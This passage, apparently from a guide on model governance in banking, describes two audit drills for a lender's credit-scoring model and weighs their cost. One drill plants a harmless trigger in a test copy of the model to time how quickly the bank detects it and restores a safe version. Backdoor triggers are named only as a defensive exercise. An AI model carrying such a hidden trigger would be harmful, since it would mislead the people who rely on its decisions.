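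The bank can test its own file in a similar way, with two exercises that staff cannot pass by adding more text to it. In the first, an auditor selects a refused application from eight months ago and asks staff to reproduce the score, the explanation and the reasons sent to the applicant. In the second, the auditor plants a harmless trigger in a test copy of the model and measures how long the bank takes to find it, withdraw the copy and restore a safe version.

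These exercises cost money, and a small lender with a simple scorecard may need only a short file and an annual drill. The bank in this example uses a complex model for most of its consumer lending decisions, so a larger effort is easier to justify. It could generate version numbers, hashes and test results automatically, but staff would still have to write the threat model, justify the acceptance criteria and decide what to do when a test fails.
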